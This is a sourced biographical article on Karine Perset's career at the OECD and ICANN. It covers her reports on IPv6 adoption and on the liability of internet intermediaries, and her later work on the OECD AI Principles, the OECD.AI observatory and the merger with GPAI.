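# Karine Perset: a career in internet and AI policy at the OECD and ICANN

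## Education, employers and the years at ICANN

Karine Perset is a Franco-American economist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. She is deputy head of its Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies. Between 2008 and 2011 she drafted OECD reports on internet addresses and online intermediaries, and at some point she became Counsellor to the director responsible for science and technology. She then moved to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates domain names and internet addresses worldwide, as an adviser to its committee of governments. By November 2020 she was back at the OECD and speaking about AI, and she was acting head of the division in 2024 and 2025.

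According to *Karine Perset*, a page on the OECD's AI website, Perset currently oversees the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, an online platform of AI policies, data and analysis. She also oversees the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that has merged its work with the OECD's, as well as a network of experts and a forum on emerging technologies.

Perset's earlier career is much harder to document. Apart from the reports, nearly everything comes from three short biographical notes: that OECD page; a speaker's note for an OECD event under the same title, OECD's *Karine Perset*; and a page by the conference organiser RegHorizon, RegHorizon's *Karine Perset*. All three list Perset as Counsellor at the OECD and adviser at ICANN, but none dates either post. The OECD speaker's note and the RegHorizon page share a whole sentence about Perset's interests and the slightly odd phrase "yet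 before", so they almost certainly draw on the same text and don't independently confirm each other. That text probably came from Perset or a colleague, as speakers' biographies usually do. The notes are still a reasonable source for the job titles, since people seldom get their own wrong.

### The OECD and its Secretariat

Governments do most of their work at the OECD in committees, where officials from the member countries compare policies, argue over drafts and negotiate common standards. The permanent staff, known as the Secretariat, gather data for these committees, write the papers that delegates discuss, and rewrite them afterwards. The Secretariat is divided into directorates, each with its own subject and director. Perset has worked in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (STI), formerly the Directorate for Science, Technology and Industry.

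An OECD report with Perset's name on it is good evidence of what Perset worked on and knew about, but it may not reflect what Perset personally believes. Typically a committee agrees that it wants a paper on a topic, a staff economist drafts it, delegates comment, and the committee agrees to release the result. The economist chooses much of the evidence and wording and deserves credit for both, but delegates can object to a conclusion their governments dislike or ask for one the economist would not have volunteered.

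A different rule applies to articles that staff publish under their own names on the OECD's AI website. According to the notice at the foot of the OECD.AI page, the opinions in them are solely those of their authors and do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI or their member countries. The notice protects the organisation, but it does much less to free staff to depart from official views, since a serving official writing on an employer's website has obvious reasons to stay close to the agreed position.

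### Degrees and the post of Counsellor

According to an undated RegHorizon page, Perset took a first degree in economics at the University of Westminster, followed by two master's degrees at Université Paris Dauphine, one in international economics and the other in information and communication technology (ICT) and telecommunications. The page gives no years for the degrees. No second source for them has been found, and neither OECD note mentions her education. There is no particular reason to doubt the degrees, which fit her later writing on the supply of internet addresses.

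The post of Counsellor is a little better documented, because the OECD itself mentions it. A counsellor to a director is a staff adviser who works closely with a directorate's management and is less involved in drafting individual reports. There is no record of what Perset did in the job. Both speaker's notes list Perset as Counsellor to the STI "Directors", while the current OECD.AI page has "Director". If the plural is deliberate, Perset served more than one of them. RegHorizon uses the directorate's older name, with "industry", for the post of Counsellor, and the newer name for Perset's job at the time of writing. That fits the speaker's notes, which place the post before ICANN.

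### How governments advise ICANN

Every device that communicates over the internet needs a numerical address, and people find websites by name, so someone has to make sure no two parties get the same address or name. ICANN's stated mission is to keep these systems of unique identifiers running stably and securely. It coordinates the allocation of internet addresses at the top level and policy on the names people register under generic endings such as .com. It also helps coordinate the root name servers, the machines at the top of the system that translates names into addresses.

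Domain names can quickly become a political matter. According to the GAC's minutes (2014), the governments that advise ICANN met in Singapore in March 2014 and complained about how long ICANN was taking to deal with their objection to .amazon. They also noted that India wanted the application for .ram stopped on religious and political grounds. ICANN's board, rather than the governments, makes the decisions. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops policy recommendations for generic endings and submits them to the board, as ICANN's *GAC-GNSO Consultation Group on GAC Early Engagement in Policy Development Processes* explains.

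Governments take part in ICANN through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which Perset advised. The committee dates from 1999 and had 162 member states in April 2016, alongside 35 intergovernmental organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Governmental Advisory Committee (part of ICANN)*. The OECD was an observer at the 2014 Singapore meeting, so Perset's two employers already had dealings with each other.

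The committee usually meets three times a year, alongside ICANN's own meetings, and writes its advice into a communiqué during each meeting. ICANN's transcript *Singapore* (2015) records the drafting plan for February 2015. Tom Dale of the committee's secretariat promised a first outline on Sunday and a fuller draft on Tuesday, and the drafting session was to start before lunch on Wednesday. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official chairing the committee, wanted a named person to supply text after each agenda item, because members had complained of late nights spent writing everything at the end.

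The committee decides by consensus. When members cannot agree, its operating principles require it to convey the full range of views. In Singapore, Gema Campillos of Spain reported that several members wanted to discuss voting or "rough consensus" for such cases, while others were firmly against it. The GAC's *Minutes of Meeting* (2016) records how the rule worked in Marrakech in March of that year. The United States government was then giving up its stewardship of key domain name functions, and the committee had to respond to proposals for making ICANN more accountable. It supported eleven of the twelve recommendations, though not a "carve-out" provision in two of them, and reported no consensus on the remaining one. Its response showed that governments disagreed on these points, but not what their different views were. The committee had "no objection" to sending the whole package to the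 board.

Once the board has the advice, it must take it into account, though it need not follow it. The GAC says on its website that if the board means to act against the advice, it must give reasons and try to find a solution that both sides can accept. If they find none, the board must state in its final decision why it did not follow the advice, according to ICANN's *The Governmental Advisory Committee and the collaboration with governments*. The procedure does not always work. In Marrakech the committee noted that the board had conceded that it did not follow the agreed steps when it turned down advice on safeguards for new domain endings. The governments concluded that pressing the point further with the board would serve no useful purpose.

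### What the committee's support staff did

Much of the committee's difficulty came from its workload. Schneider, the chair, told members in Singapore in 2015 that following everything at ICANN was nearly impossible. Many consultations had drawn little or no response from governments, which Schneider attributed to a lack of resources rather than a lack of interest. A year earlier, the GAC had asked ICANN for overviews of complicated subjects before each meeting and for staff briefings on whether companies were complying with its safeguards. Officials who cover ICANN as one part of a ministry job cannot read all the material themselves, so they depend on someone who has read it.

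In March 2016 the GAC had what it called a "hybrid" secretariat. ICANN employed some of the support staff, and an outside firm, the Australian Continuous Improvement Group (ACIG), acted as an independent secretariat. Brazil, Norway and the Netherlands were paying for ACIG but warned that they could not keep doing so alone. In Marrakech, Peru, Switzerland and the European Commission promised money.

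The minutes list who was responsible for each follow-up task, by name or group, so they give a fair picture of the work. ICANN's staff, alone or with others, were to pursue the workload problem with the board, help draft the schedule for the next meeting, prepare a report on a meeting of ministers, and keep in touch with the rest of ICANN about the use of two-letter country codes in domain names. ACIG wrote briefing papers and ran the elections for vice-chairs. The GAC's agenda (2016) for the following meeting, in Helsinki in June 2016, lists briefings by ICANN's support staff among the session materials. The independent support later ended, and ICANN's own policy staff were providing all of the support by the time ICANN's slides on the collaboration with governments listed 178 members.

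The only committee business that a dated record connects to Perset is an item on the Helsinki agenda about services that hide the identity of people who register domain names. Anyone could look up the holder of a name in a public directory called WHOIS. A proxy service lists its own name and contact details there in place of the customer's, while a privacy service keeps the customer's name and replaces only the contact details. About one domain in five used one of these services, according to the GAC's slides for the session, *Privacy and Proxy (P/P) Services Accreditation Issues* (2016).

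A GNSO working group had proposed having ICANN accredit these services. Governments liked the idea but had raised three objections in September 2015. They wanted the services to keep police requests confidential where local law required or permitted it, since warning a suspect could wreck an investigation. They feared the proposed definition of a law enforcement authority would let a service ignore police from another country. They also wanted to bar websites that sell goods or services from hiding their owners.

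The working group's final report adopted none of this. The group said it lacked the law enforcement expertise to address confidentiality, and it had taken its definition of the police from ICANN's existing contract with the companies that sell domain names. It rejected the ban on commercial users outright because commercial activity was hard to define and most public comments had stressed the risks to privacy, including for people who run small businesses from home.

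Under the committee's rules, the governments could have advised the board to reject the report. The slides suggest a less confrontational course: settling the objections while ICANN put the policy into effect, a process of one to two and a half years. They rate this as feasible for confidentiality, possibly feasible for foreign police, and difficult for commercial websites, where the working group had explicitly decided the other way. They also include draft advice to the board, with a rationale. Papers like these have influence because tired delegates often start from the text in front of them. But the governments decide whether to adopt that text, and the slides are unsigned, so neither their contents nor the committee's advice in general can be credited to Perset.

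### Dating the ICANN post

An email header connects Perset to Schneider's invitation to the session on privacy and proxy services. Mary Wong, a senior policy director at ICANN, forwarded the invitation to the GNSO's council on 15 June 2016. Glen (2016), writing under the same subject line, pointed councillors to a published copy, whose web address dates the letter to 10 June. Stephanie Perrin, one of the recipients, asked who was welcome and got an answer. The header of her thank-you note, Perrin (2016), in *GAC invitation to session on Privacy and Proxy Services Accreditation in Helsinki*, lists identifiers for the earlier messages in the chain, and the first includes the address karine.perset@icann.org.

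Mail programs normally list such identifiers from oldest to newest, so Perset most likely sent the chair's letter to a colleague, who passed it on to the council. That would be ordinary work for someone who supports the committee, and it fits the title of "Advisor" in the biographical notes. This is an inference, because nobody in the thread quotes Perset's message. The address places Perset on ICANN's side of the hybrid secretariat and not, as far as one can tell, with ACIG. It also gives the notes some support from a record that Perset did not write as a biography.

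The available records don't give a start date, end date or fuller job title for Perset's ICANN post. She was still credited on OECD reports in 2011, and the OECD.AI page includes a presentation she gave on 5 November 2020 at an OECD webinar about AI and COVID-19 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Her years at ICANN therefore fall somewhere between 2011 and late 2020 and include June 2016. She was probably Counsellor for part of the early years of that period, though that job may have overlapped with the reports.

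## OECD reports on internet addresses and online intermediaries

The earliest OECD report known to carry Perset's name dates from 2008, but there may be an older publication from 2004. In its entry for Perset's *Internet Addressing* (2010), the library catalogue EconBiz lists other items by the same person, including one dated 2004 with no title given. No other record of this item has turned up, and it could be a student thesis or the work of someone else called Karine Perset.

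The signed reports deal with the shortage of internet addresses and the responsibilities of companies that carry other people's content. Both subjects were on the agenda of an OECD ministerial meeting in Seoul in June 2008.

### Why addresses were running out

In 2008 nearly all internet traffic used version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), the rules by which devices address and exchange data. An IPv4 address has 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. That was ample in the early 1980s, when engineers adopted the standard and fewer than 500 machines were connected. In *Economic Considerations in the Management of IPv4 and in the Deployment of IPv6*, Perset (2008) wrote that the internet had grown to over 500 million machines and 1.32 billion users. Only 16% of the address space remained unallocated, and some experts expected it to run out in 2010 or 2011.

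Engineers had foreseen the shortage of addresses. In the 1990s they began to require networks to show that they needed the addresses they requested, and they introduced network address translation (NAT), which lets many machines share one public address. Between 1993 and 1998 they also designed a replacement, IPv6, which uses 128-bit addresses and has a practically inexhaustible supply of them.

A device that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, because the two versions arrange their data packets differently and an IPv4 packet has no room for the longer IPv6 address. Perset described three ways around this. A device can run both versions at once ("dual stack"), isolated IPv6 networks can reach each other by wrapping their packets inside IPv4 ones ("tunnelling"), or a machine in the middle can translate between the versions. All three methods need some IPv4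 addresses, so a company that waited until those had run out would also find it harder to move to IPv6.

Firms nevertheless had good reasons to delay adopting IPv6. They would have to pay for new equipment, training and several years of planning immediately, while most of the benefits would come later and only if enough others adopted it too. A website gains little from IPv6 if few visitors have it, and an internet provider gains little from offering it if few websites use it. Meanwhile, firms could use NAT to put more machines behind each address, or try to obtain unused IPv4 addresses from others. Perset expected firms to pursue all these options in parallel, but considered IPv6 the only sustainable one. This analysis of incentives was probably the most an economist could add, since in 2007 ICANN and all five regional address registries had already urged everyone to adopt IPv6.

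Perset's recommendations are much milder than that argument might suggest, and include no subsidies or legal deadlines. She asks governments to raise awareness, adopt IPv6 in their own networks and public services, and work together to track its progress. They should also help developing countries with the change and make sure that the long period with both versions in use does not entrench dominant companies. Private companies would not have to do anything, but governments buy a lot of equipment, so their purchases could supply some of the missing demand.

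An OECD committee agreed to release the report in March 2008. The foreword thanks engineers from Comcast, Cisco and the Asia-Pacific address registry, among others, but attributes the interpretations to the author unless otherwise stated. Perset therefore deserves more credit for this argument than staff usually do for a committee paper.

The ministers in Seoul adopted their declaration on 18 June 2008. Five days later, Perset spoke in Paris at an ICANN workshop for the committee that represents ordinary internet users. According to the OECD's slides, *The Transition from IPv4 to IPv6* (2008), more than 40 governments had adopted the declaration, and its passage on addresses drew on the OECD's report. The declaration committed them to encourage IPv6, particularly among governments and large private users of IPv4 addresses. Perset told the workshop that the role of government was "not about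 regulation" but about working with technical experts and business. The slides also include a warning that unrecorded transfers of IPv4 addresses could create problems for security and consumer protection.

### Measuring IPv6 in 2010

At the Paris workshop, Perset had also asked what could be measured, who would do it and who would pay. Possible measures included the growth of the IPv6 routing table and traffic at the exchange points where networks meet. The follow-up report of April 2010 used several of these measures. By then 8% of IPv4 addresses remained, and Perset expected them to run out in 2012.

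No single figure can show how much of the internet uses IPv6, because nobody can observe the whole network. Perset therefore collected indicators of infrastructure readiness and actual use, as well as surveys of network operators.

| Indicator | Share with IPv6 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Installed operating systems capable of IPv6 | over 90% | January 2010 |
| Users whose operating system supported it by default | about 25% | January 2010 |
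| Internet exchange points | at least 23% | early 2010 |
| Transit networks, which carry traffic between other networks | 20% | early 2010 |
| All networks | 5.5% | early 2010 |
| 1,000 most popular websites | 1.45% | January 2010 |
| 1 million most popular websites | 0.15% | January 2010 |
| Users who had a working connection and used it when offered | 0.25% | September 2009 |

The figure for users is the most informative, because it counts only users whose device, internet provider and destination website all support IPv6. It comes from a year-long experiment by Google, and was just under 0.2% a year earlier. Most people already owned a computer that could use IPv6, but almost none had an internet connection that supported it.

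Some of the other indicators were easily skewed. The share of the top 1,000 websites with IPv6 rose from 1.45% to 8% by March 2010, when the count included Google's sites, while the share of the top million barely moved. The report also left out private networks, where companies were using IPv6 but outsiders could not easily measure it. In her 2008 slides, Perset had put IPv6 at 21% of exchange points and 3.3% of networks. The definitions may not match exactly, but progress over the two years seems to have been modest.

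Perset concluded that IPv6 was growing faster than IPv4, but from a low base and far too slowly to be ready in time. According to the new report, the 2008 recommendations "remain valid". This is a little unsatisfying, because two more years of raising awareness were unlikely to give firms a reason to move first if they didn't already have one.

The central pool ran out before 2012, on 3 February 2011, when the last five blocks went to the regional registries, so the 2008 forecast was the more accurate one for that pool. The registries still had stocks of their own, and Europe's did not reach its final reserve until September 2012. Since then, NAT and a market in second-hand addresses have kept IPv4 in use much longer than Perset implied when she described them as short-term measures. IPv6 use has still grown a great deal, and by 2025 Google measured it at between 40% and 50% of its users.

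Network engineers discussed the 2010 work on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group. One, who signed only as randy, recommended reading Perset's original text instead of a website's excerpt because the work was "as usual, good enough" to deserve it. Another praised the line about regulation and wondered whether governments would ever understand it.

The network operators were less impressed by the progress of IPv6 itself. Bill Herrin looked at Perset's chart of working deployments and calculated that, at that rate, networks with only IPv4 would take a few hundred years to become a minority. He wanted governments to consider stronger incentives. Another member replied that growth was already accelerating. Someone proposed giving every network a free block of IPv6 addresses on condition that it use them within 24 months. One member doubted that this would encourage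 serious use, but the operator of a community network answered that negotiating with the registry for addresses was what was holding the network back. These few emails cannot represent the whole profession, but the operators took Perset's numbers seriously enough to base arguments on them.

### Responsibility for other people's content

The Seoul declaration also invited the OECD to examine the role of intermediaries in meeting policy goals for the internet. The first result was Perset's *The Economic and Social Role of Internet Intermediaries* (2010). Perset defined intermediaries as firms that give access to, host, transmit or index content from others, or that provide internet-based services to others. This covers internet service providers (ISPs), hosting companies, search engines, online marketplaces, payment systems and what the OECD called participative platforms, such as Facebook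 and YouTube.

The definition is very broad, and speakers objected to this at a workshop Perset chaired at the Internet Governance Forum in Lithuania in September 2010. Elon University's *The Role of Internet Intermediaries In Advancing Public Policy Objectives* (2010) records that Joe Alhadeff of the software company Oracle complained that people used the term too loosely. Kurt Opsahl of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that a café with WiFi or a blogger who allows comments is an intermediary too. Perset said the need to control illegal and copyright-infringing material had to be balanced against the risk that making intermediaries liable for their users could endanger free speech, privacy, innovation and competition.

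The OECD published the whole project as a book in 2011. The first part covers the definition and the economics, the second covers public policy, and the third summarises a workshop. Perset prepared the second part, *The Role of Internet Intermediaries in Advancing Public Policy Objectives* (2011), under the guidance of a colleague, Dimitri Ypsilanti. Its conclusions cannot all be attributed to Perset, because Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University drafted several of the case studies, and the legal section draws extensively on work by Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Strathclyde.

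By the early 2000s, most OECD countries had adopted similar rules for online intermediaries. Intermediaries were not responsible for what their users posted and had no general duty to monitor it, but they had certain obligations, such as removing illegal material when notified. They had won this protection by arguing that liability would stifle a young industry, that they could not check everything that passed through their systems, and that it was unfair to hold them responsible for other people's content.

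The OECD considered whether these arguments still held. The industry was no longer young, although new firms still entered it. Software such as YouTube's Content ID could match uploaded videos against copyrighted works, but no program could judge whether a statement was libellous. A site that sold advertising around its users' uploads also looked less like a postal service. Courts already disagreed, with a French court holding eBay responsible for failing to prevent sales of counterfeit luxury goods and an American court rejecting a very similar claim by the jeweller Tiffany.

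The arrangement also gave firms a reason to remove too much. A host may lose its protection from liability if it ignores a valid complaint, but it usually risks very little by deleting lawful material. The OECD cited American research in which almost a third of copyright takedown requests had substantive or procedural flaws.

The case studies show how much the answer depends on the problem:

- **Gambling.** The United States required payment companies to block illegal online bets. This significantly reduced the American market, but the companies blocked legal gambling as well, because they could recognise a bet without being able to tell whether it was lawful.
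- **Cybersecurity.** ISPs in Japan and Korea notified customers whose computers were infected and helped them, under voluntary codes. The OECD viewed this favourably, partly because voluntary schemes and publicly funded support centres can limit the burden on small firms.
- **Illegal content.** ISPs widely used blacklists to block images of child sexual abuse. The OECD wanted due process, accountability and transparency wherever governments made filtering mandatory, and noted that extending the lists to other material was controversial.
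- **Copyright.** The OECD compared removing material on request, forwarding complaints to users, and "graduated response", in which repeated allegations can cost a user their internet access. It endorsed none of them, asked for evidence on costs and effectiveness, and suggested considering faster adjudication.
- **Payment fraud.** Card companies had systems to verify online buyers, but the banks that issued cards had little reason to promote them, since merchants got most of the benefit and the banks took on the liability. As with IPv6, the party that had to pay was not the one that gained.

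Other studies dealt with counterfeit goods and with companies operating in countries that censor the internet.

*Workshop Summary* (Perset and Mantecón-Guillén, 2010) reports a more general test from a workshop held in Paris in June 2010. Participants argued that making an intermediary liable for its users can reduce the total cost to society, provided that the intermediary is in the best position to detect the wrongdoing and can absorb costs that its decisions would otherwise impose on outsiders. They also agreed that an intermediary should not be required to intervene just because it is technically able to. This helps explain why there was more agreement about infected computers, which an ISP can often spot, than about copyright, where legality may depend on an exception that only a court can settle.

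Overall, the OECD credited limits on liability with helping the internet economy grow, and wanted governments to weigh costs and fundamental rights before adding new duties. It doubted that one rule could suit every kind of firm. That seems sensible, but it left governments to decide how much ISPs and platforms should do to enforce copyright, which was the most contentious question.

### Objections from civil society

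Civil liberties groups took part in this work through the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), which advises the OECD. CSISAC's *Comments to OECD on Information Intermediaries* (2009) responded to an outline of the project. CSISAC considered limits on liability the key driver of innovation online, and thought new copyright measures were threatening these limits to protect obsolete business models. It wanted the OECD to compare how different takedown systems affected speech, and to recommend rules that would stop ISPs from discriminating between kinds of content. The following summer, CSISAC's *New Report from the OECD on Internet Intermediaries* (2010) mentioned that the group had sent extensive comments on Perset's paper and on the concept of "best practices".

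The foreword to the policy part of the book thanks CSISAC, along with business and technical groups, for expert input, but does not explain how each comment was handled. The text reflects several of CSISAC's concerns: it defends limits on liability, discusses the danger that takedown requests pose to free speech, and calls for safeguards for privacy and due process. CSISAC's input may not be the reason, since many internet companies also wanted limits on liability.

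The OECD and CSISAC disagreed more about copyright. The OECD considered online infringement a sizeable problem, though it admitted that figures were scarce. It said nobody was proposing to hold intermediaries responsible for the wrongs of others, and that the debate was only about how much care they should take in running their businesses. I doubt this reassured CSISAC, because a duty of care could easily lead to the filtering it feared.

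The disagreement became public in June 2011, over a separate OECD communiqué on principles for internet policy. Under one passage, quoted by the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, governments would bring the parties together to identify when intermediaries could help rights holders or reduce illegal content. CSISAC (2011) objected that intermediaries were neither competent nor appropriate judges of what was legal, and that courts should make such decisions. Negotiators reopened the draft on 28 June, but CSISAC still declined to endorse the final version released the next day. The communiqué covered some of the same topics as Perset's reports, but there is no evidence that Perset drafted it.

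### The 2012 *Internet Economy Outlook*

Perset's last known credit from this period is in the *OECD Internet Economy Outlook* (Reynolds, Serra Vallejo and colleagues, 2012), a broad survey of trends and government priorities. The foreword lists her among several staff who drafted the report under Taylor Reynolds, so no particular chapter can be credited to her. It also lists her in the OECD's Information, Communications and Consumer Policy Division, which suggests that she was still there for at least part of the drafting. She therefore probably moved to ICANN in 2012 or later, although a foreword may also credit someone who has already left.

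## From running the AI observatory to deputy head of the AI division

Perset returned to the OECD between June 2016, when she still had an ICANN email address, and 10 February 2017, by which time she had the OECD address and telephone number printed on the cover of the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017). The two organisations had been in contact while she was at ICANN, since Acoca, Bourassa and colleagues (2015), in *OECD Digital Economy 2015*, thanked "Karine Perset from ICANN" for useful insights.

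The forum, a half-day meeting about AI, took place in Paris on 17 November 2016. Perset may already have been back by then, because the staff contact for a summary often helps write it, but the document does not name an author.

### Three projects on AI

AI was a new subject for Perset and fairly new for the OECD. Every two years, delegates to its Committee on Digital Economy Policy chose an issue for a forum of this kind. In 2016 they chose AI, encouraged by Japan's communications ministry. Speakers from Google, Facebook, IBM and several research bodies described what the technology could do. Participants worried about jobs, about a few companies and governments controlling AI, and about decisions that nobody could explain. Several wanted the OECD to write general guidelines.

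Perset and many others wrote the division's next broad survey, *OECD Digital Economy Outlook 2017* (Bernat, Bourassa and colleagues, 2017). In December 2017 she and her colleague Nobuhisa Nishigata organised a session on AI at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. The session report (IGF, 2017) gives her title as economist and policy analyst in the Digital Economy Policy Division. She told an audience of about 120 that the committee was only beginning its analysis of AI and planned to consider high-level principles.

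The plans were much more definite ten months later. In *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, Perset and Nishigata (2018) told a network of parliamentarians about three projects: a book on AI's effects on the economy and society, an online observatory to open in 2019, and a set of principles that OECD governments might adopt.

The book *Artificial Intelligence in Society* came out in 2019. Its credits are the best evidence of Perset's own work in these years, because they describe tasks as well as titles. They list Perset, Nishigata and Aranda as the core authors, and Perset also did the overall editing and co-ordination. Several colleagues drafted parts of the text, three managers provided oversight, and government delegates contributed "comments and amendments". It was therefore a committee paper of the usual OECD kind, but Perset had more influence on it than any other member of staff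 below the managers.

### From analyst to acting head

The observatory opened in 2020, a year later than planned. Perset ran it from early on, but the OECD was slow to give her a matching title. A 2021 speaker's note describes her as the administrator of OECD.AI and manager of its network of experts, but still gives her title as "Economist/Policy Analyst".

By 2022 she was head of the AI Unit in the Digital Economy Policy Division. At the OECD's digital ministerial meeting in Gran Canaria that December, she was listed as "Head, OECD.AI Policy Observatory", and as head of the unit in the biography underneath. These were probably two names for one job, with the observatory better known to outsiders. Perset, Reimsbach-Kounatze and colleagues wrote a background paper for the same meeting under the supervision of Audrey Plonk, who then headed the division.

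The OECD gave AI its own division in 2024. On 4 April, *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD* (Sheehan and Perset, 2024) listed Perset under "STI/DEP", the code for digital economy policy. The OECD's speaker page for a summit in Serbia later that year, *Karine Laurence Perset*, listed her as acting head of division under a new code, "STI/AIEDT". Unless someone updated that page after the summit, the OECD set up the division between those two dates. No announcement or founding date has turned up. The OECD merged with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in the same months, which would have been a good reason to reorganise, but no document connects the two.

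| Title | Known dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Economist/policy analyst, Digital Economy Policy Division | December 2017 | IGF |
| Economist/policy analyst; administrator of OECD.AI | 2021 | OECD speaker's note |
| Head of the AI Unit, Digital Economy Policy Division | 2022 to 2024 | OECD speaker's notes from 2022 and 2024 |
| Acting head of the AI division | 2024 to April 2025 | OECD; Singapore conference page |
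| Deputy head of the AI division | November 2025 to November 2026 | OECD.AI profile |

These are the dates on which a source gives each title, so Perset may have held any of them for longer.

### Who heads the division

An acting head does much the same daily work as a permanent head, but only until someone is appointed to the permanent post. A deputy head reports to the head, takes on delegated work and normally stands in when the head is away. No OECD source shows that Perset was ever the permanent head.

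Sara Rendtorff-Smith has held that post since January 2026, according to her OECD staff profile. She came from outside the organisation, having been chief policy adviser on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations. Before that, she led applied research on AI policy at MIT and worked for the UN in several conflict zones.

Perset's OECD.AI profile already listed her as deputy head on 19 November 2025, at least six weeks before Rendtorff-Smith started. The OECD may have changed Perset's title once it had chosen a head, or another manager may have filled in as head in the meantime.

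Some outside pages have added to the confusion. The AI Standards Hub still called Perset acting head in March 2026, and the GRI Institute called her head in May. Conference organisers and membership bodies have little reason to correct old biographies, and the GRI Institute notes on its page that Perset has not written a biography for it. Kevin Werbach also introduces her as acting head on his podcast, The Road to Accountable AI, which was probably right when they recorded the interview. The OECD is the better authority on its own staff, and its profile of Perset still listed her as deputy head on 23 November 2026. There is no sign of a later change in either post.

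How the two women divide the work is less clear. A 2026 speaker's note lists Rendtorff-Smith as overseeing the same four things as Perset's profile does for Perset, from OECD.AI to the Global Forum on Emerging Technologies. But Perset's profile reuses the description from her time as acting head with only the title changed, so it is good evidence of what she was responsible for in 2024 and 2025 but weaker evidence of what she does now. Presumably Rendtorff-Smith is responsible for all of the work and Perset manages a large part of it.

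Plonk is now deputy director of the STI Directorate and oversees AI, data, security and connectivity, according to ITU's *Audrey Plonk* (2026). Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud leads the unit for emerging digital technologies, under the head and deputy head.

### The OECD AI Principles

Most of the division's work consists of helping governments apply the OECD AI Principles. Five of these describe what trustworthy AI should be like. It should:

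- benefit people and the planet
- respect human rights, values and fairness
- be transparent and explainable
- be robust, secure and safe
- have people or organisations who are accountable for it

Another five cover what governments should work on: research and development, access to data and computing power, the regulatory environment, jobs and skills, and international cooperation. The formal text is an OECD Recommendation, which carries political weight but is not legally binding.

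To prepare the Principles, the OECD assembled an expert group, AIGO, in 2018. National delegations nominated some members and the Secretariat invited others. Wonki Min, who chaired the digital committee, also chaired the group. Participants included Bertrand Pailhes, who co-ordinated France's AI strategy, and Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo. The experts worked out what the principles should cover, and the committee then formally proposed them. The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the proposal on 22 May 2019 (OECD, *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The following month, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

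Revisions also go to the Council. In November 2023 it approved a new definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The possible outputs include "content", so the definition covers programs that write text or make pictures. The OECD updated the Principles again in 2024.

The GRI Institute credits Perset with "a key role" in developing the Principles. This is plausible, since she presented the plans for them in 2017 and 2018 while editing the companion book. But the institute's page is a poor source, and no wording in the Principles is recorded as hers. It is safest to say that she was one of the main staff members supporting the work, and that governments negotiated and adopted the result.

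### OECD.AI and the expert groups

The observatory is the part of the portfolio with which Perset has the longest connection. In 2018 she and Nishigata described it as a centre for evidence, debate and guidance on how to make sure that the use of AI is beneficial. It has since grown well beyond a library of national policies. The site menu above a blog post of 4 December 2026, the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, lists several tools:

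- a catalogue of methods and metrics for building trustworthy AI
- a monitor of AI incidents and hazards
- the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, through which developers of advanced AI can submit reports on how they reduce risks
- the OECD.AI Index, which assesses countries' progress in applying the Recommendation

The index is probably the most delicate of these for the Secretariat, because it assesses the same governments that direct and pay for the OECD's work. Developers can choose whether to take part in the reporting framework, so the reports may contain little about the companies that most need watching.

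The OECD's network of experts also dates from 2020. Perset's profile connects her to five of its groups:

- AI Compute, which deals with computing capacity and its environmental impact
- AI Incidents
- AI Risk & Accountability
- AI Futures
- AI, Data and Privacy

The profile also lists her as a member of the Secretariat, so she most likely belongs to these groups as the official responsible for supporting them. The only detailed example is the AI Futures group's first meeting, in 2023. Perset opened it, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), but three co-chairs from outside the Secretariat led the group: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein of the German labour ministry. Such groups can advise governments but cannot commit them to anything.

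### The merger with GPAI

GPAI began as a separate partnership of governments, with its own members and working groups, but it was always closely tied to the OECD. Thomas-Raynaud joined the OECD in August 2020 to head GPAI's secretariat, according to the OECD's *Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud*. GPAI and the OECD did overlapping work, often for the same governments.

The OECD and GPAI announced at a GPAI summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024 that they were combining their work on AI. The OECD describes the aim as putting the AI Principles into practice. The combined partnership uses GPAI's name and covers the AI work of both GPAI and the OECD's member countries. This gives the OECD's work a wider reach, since neither India nor Serbia, which hosted the two summits in 2024, is an OECD member.

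For the staff, the merger meant bringing two sets of experts together, which is why Perset's profile refers to an "integrated" network. The OECD.AI menu now lists GPAI's old subjects, such as data governance and responsible AI, next to the OECD's own. "Data Governance" and "AI, Data & Privacy" are still separate entries, which leaves some duplication. Overseeing GPAI probably involves a lot of this kind of tidying up, as well as preparing meetings and publications. The member governments decide its priorities.

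### Emerging technologies and help for governments

Perset is less closely connected to the Global Forum on Emerging Technologies, which Thomas-Raynaud set up in 2023 and leads under the shorter name Global Forum on Technology. It brings governments, companies and others together to discuss the long-term opportunities and risks of new technologies, such as quantum computing, before they are widely used. The policy work of Thomas-Raynaud's unit comes under the Digital Policy Committee, formerly the digital economy committee.

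The remaining responsibility in Perset's profile is to help governments manage the opportunities and challenges of AI. The OECD does this partly by reviewing individual countries' policies. It published reviews of Germany and Egypt in 2024, according to the OECD's *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*. In 2026 it launched the AI Policy Toolkit, which officials can use to map their country's existing policies, identify priorities and look up examples from elsewhere.

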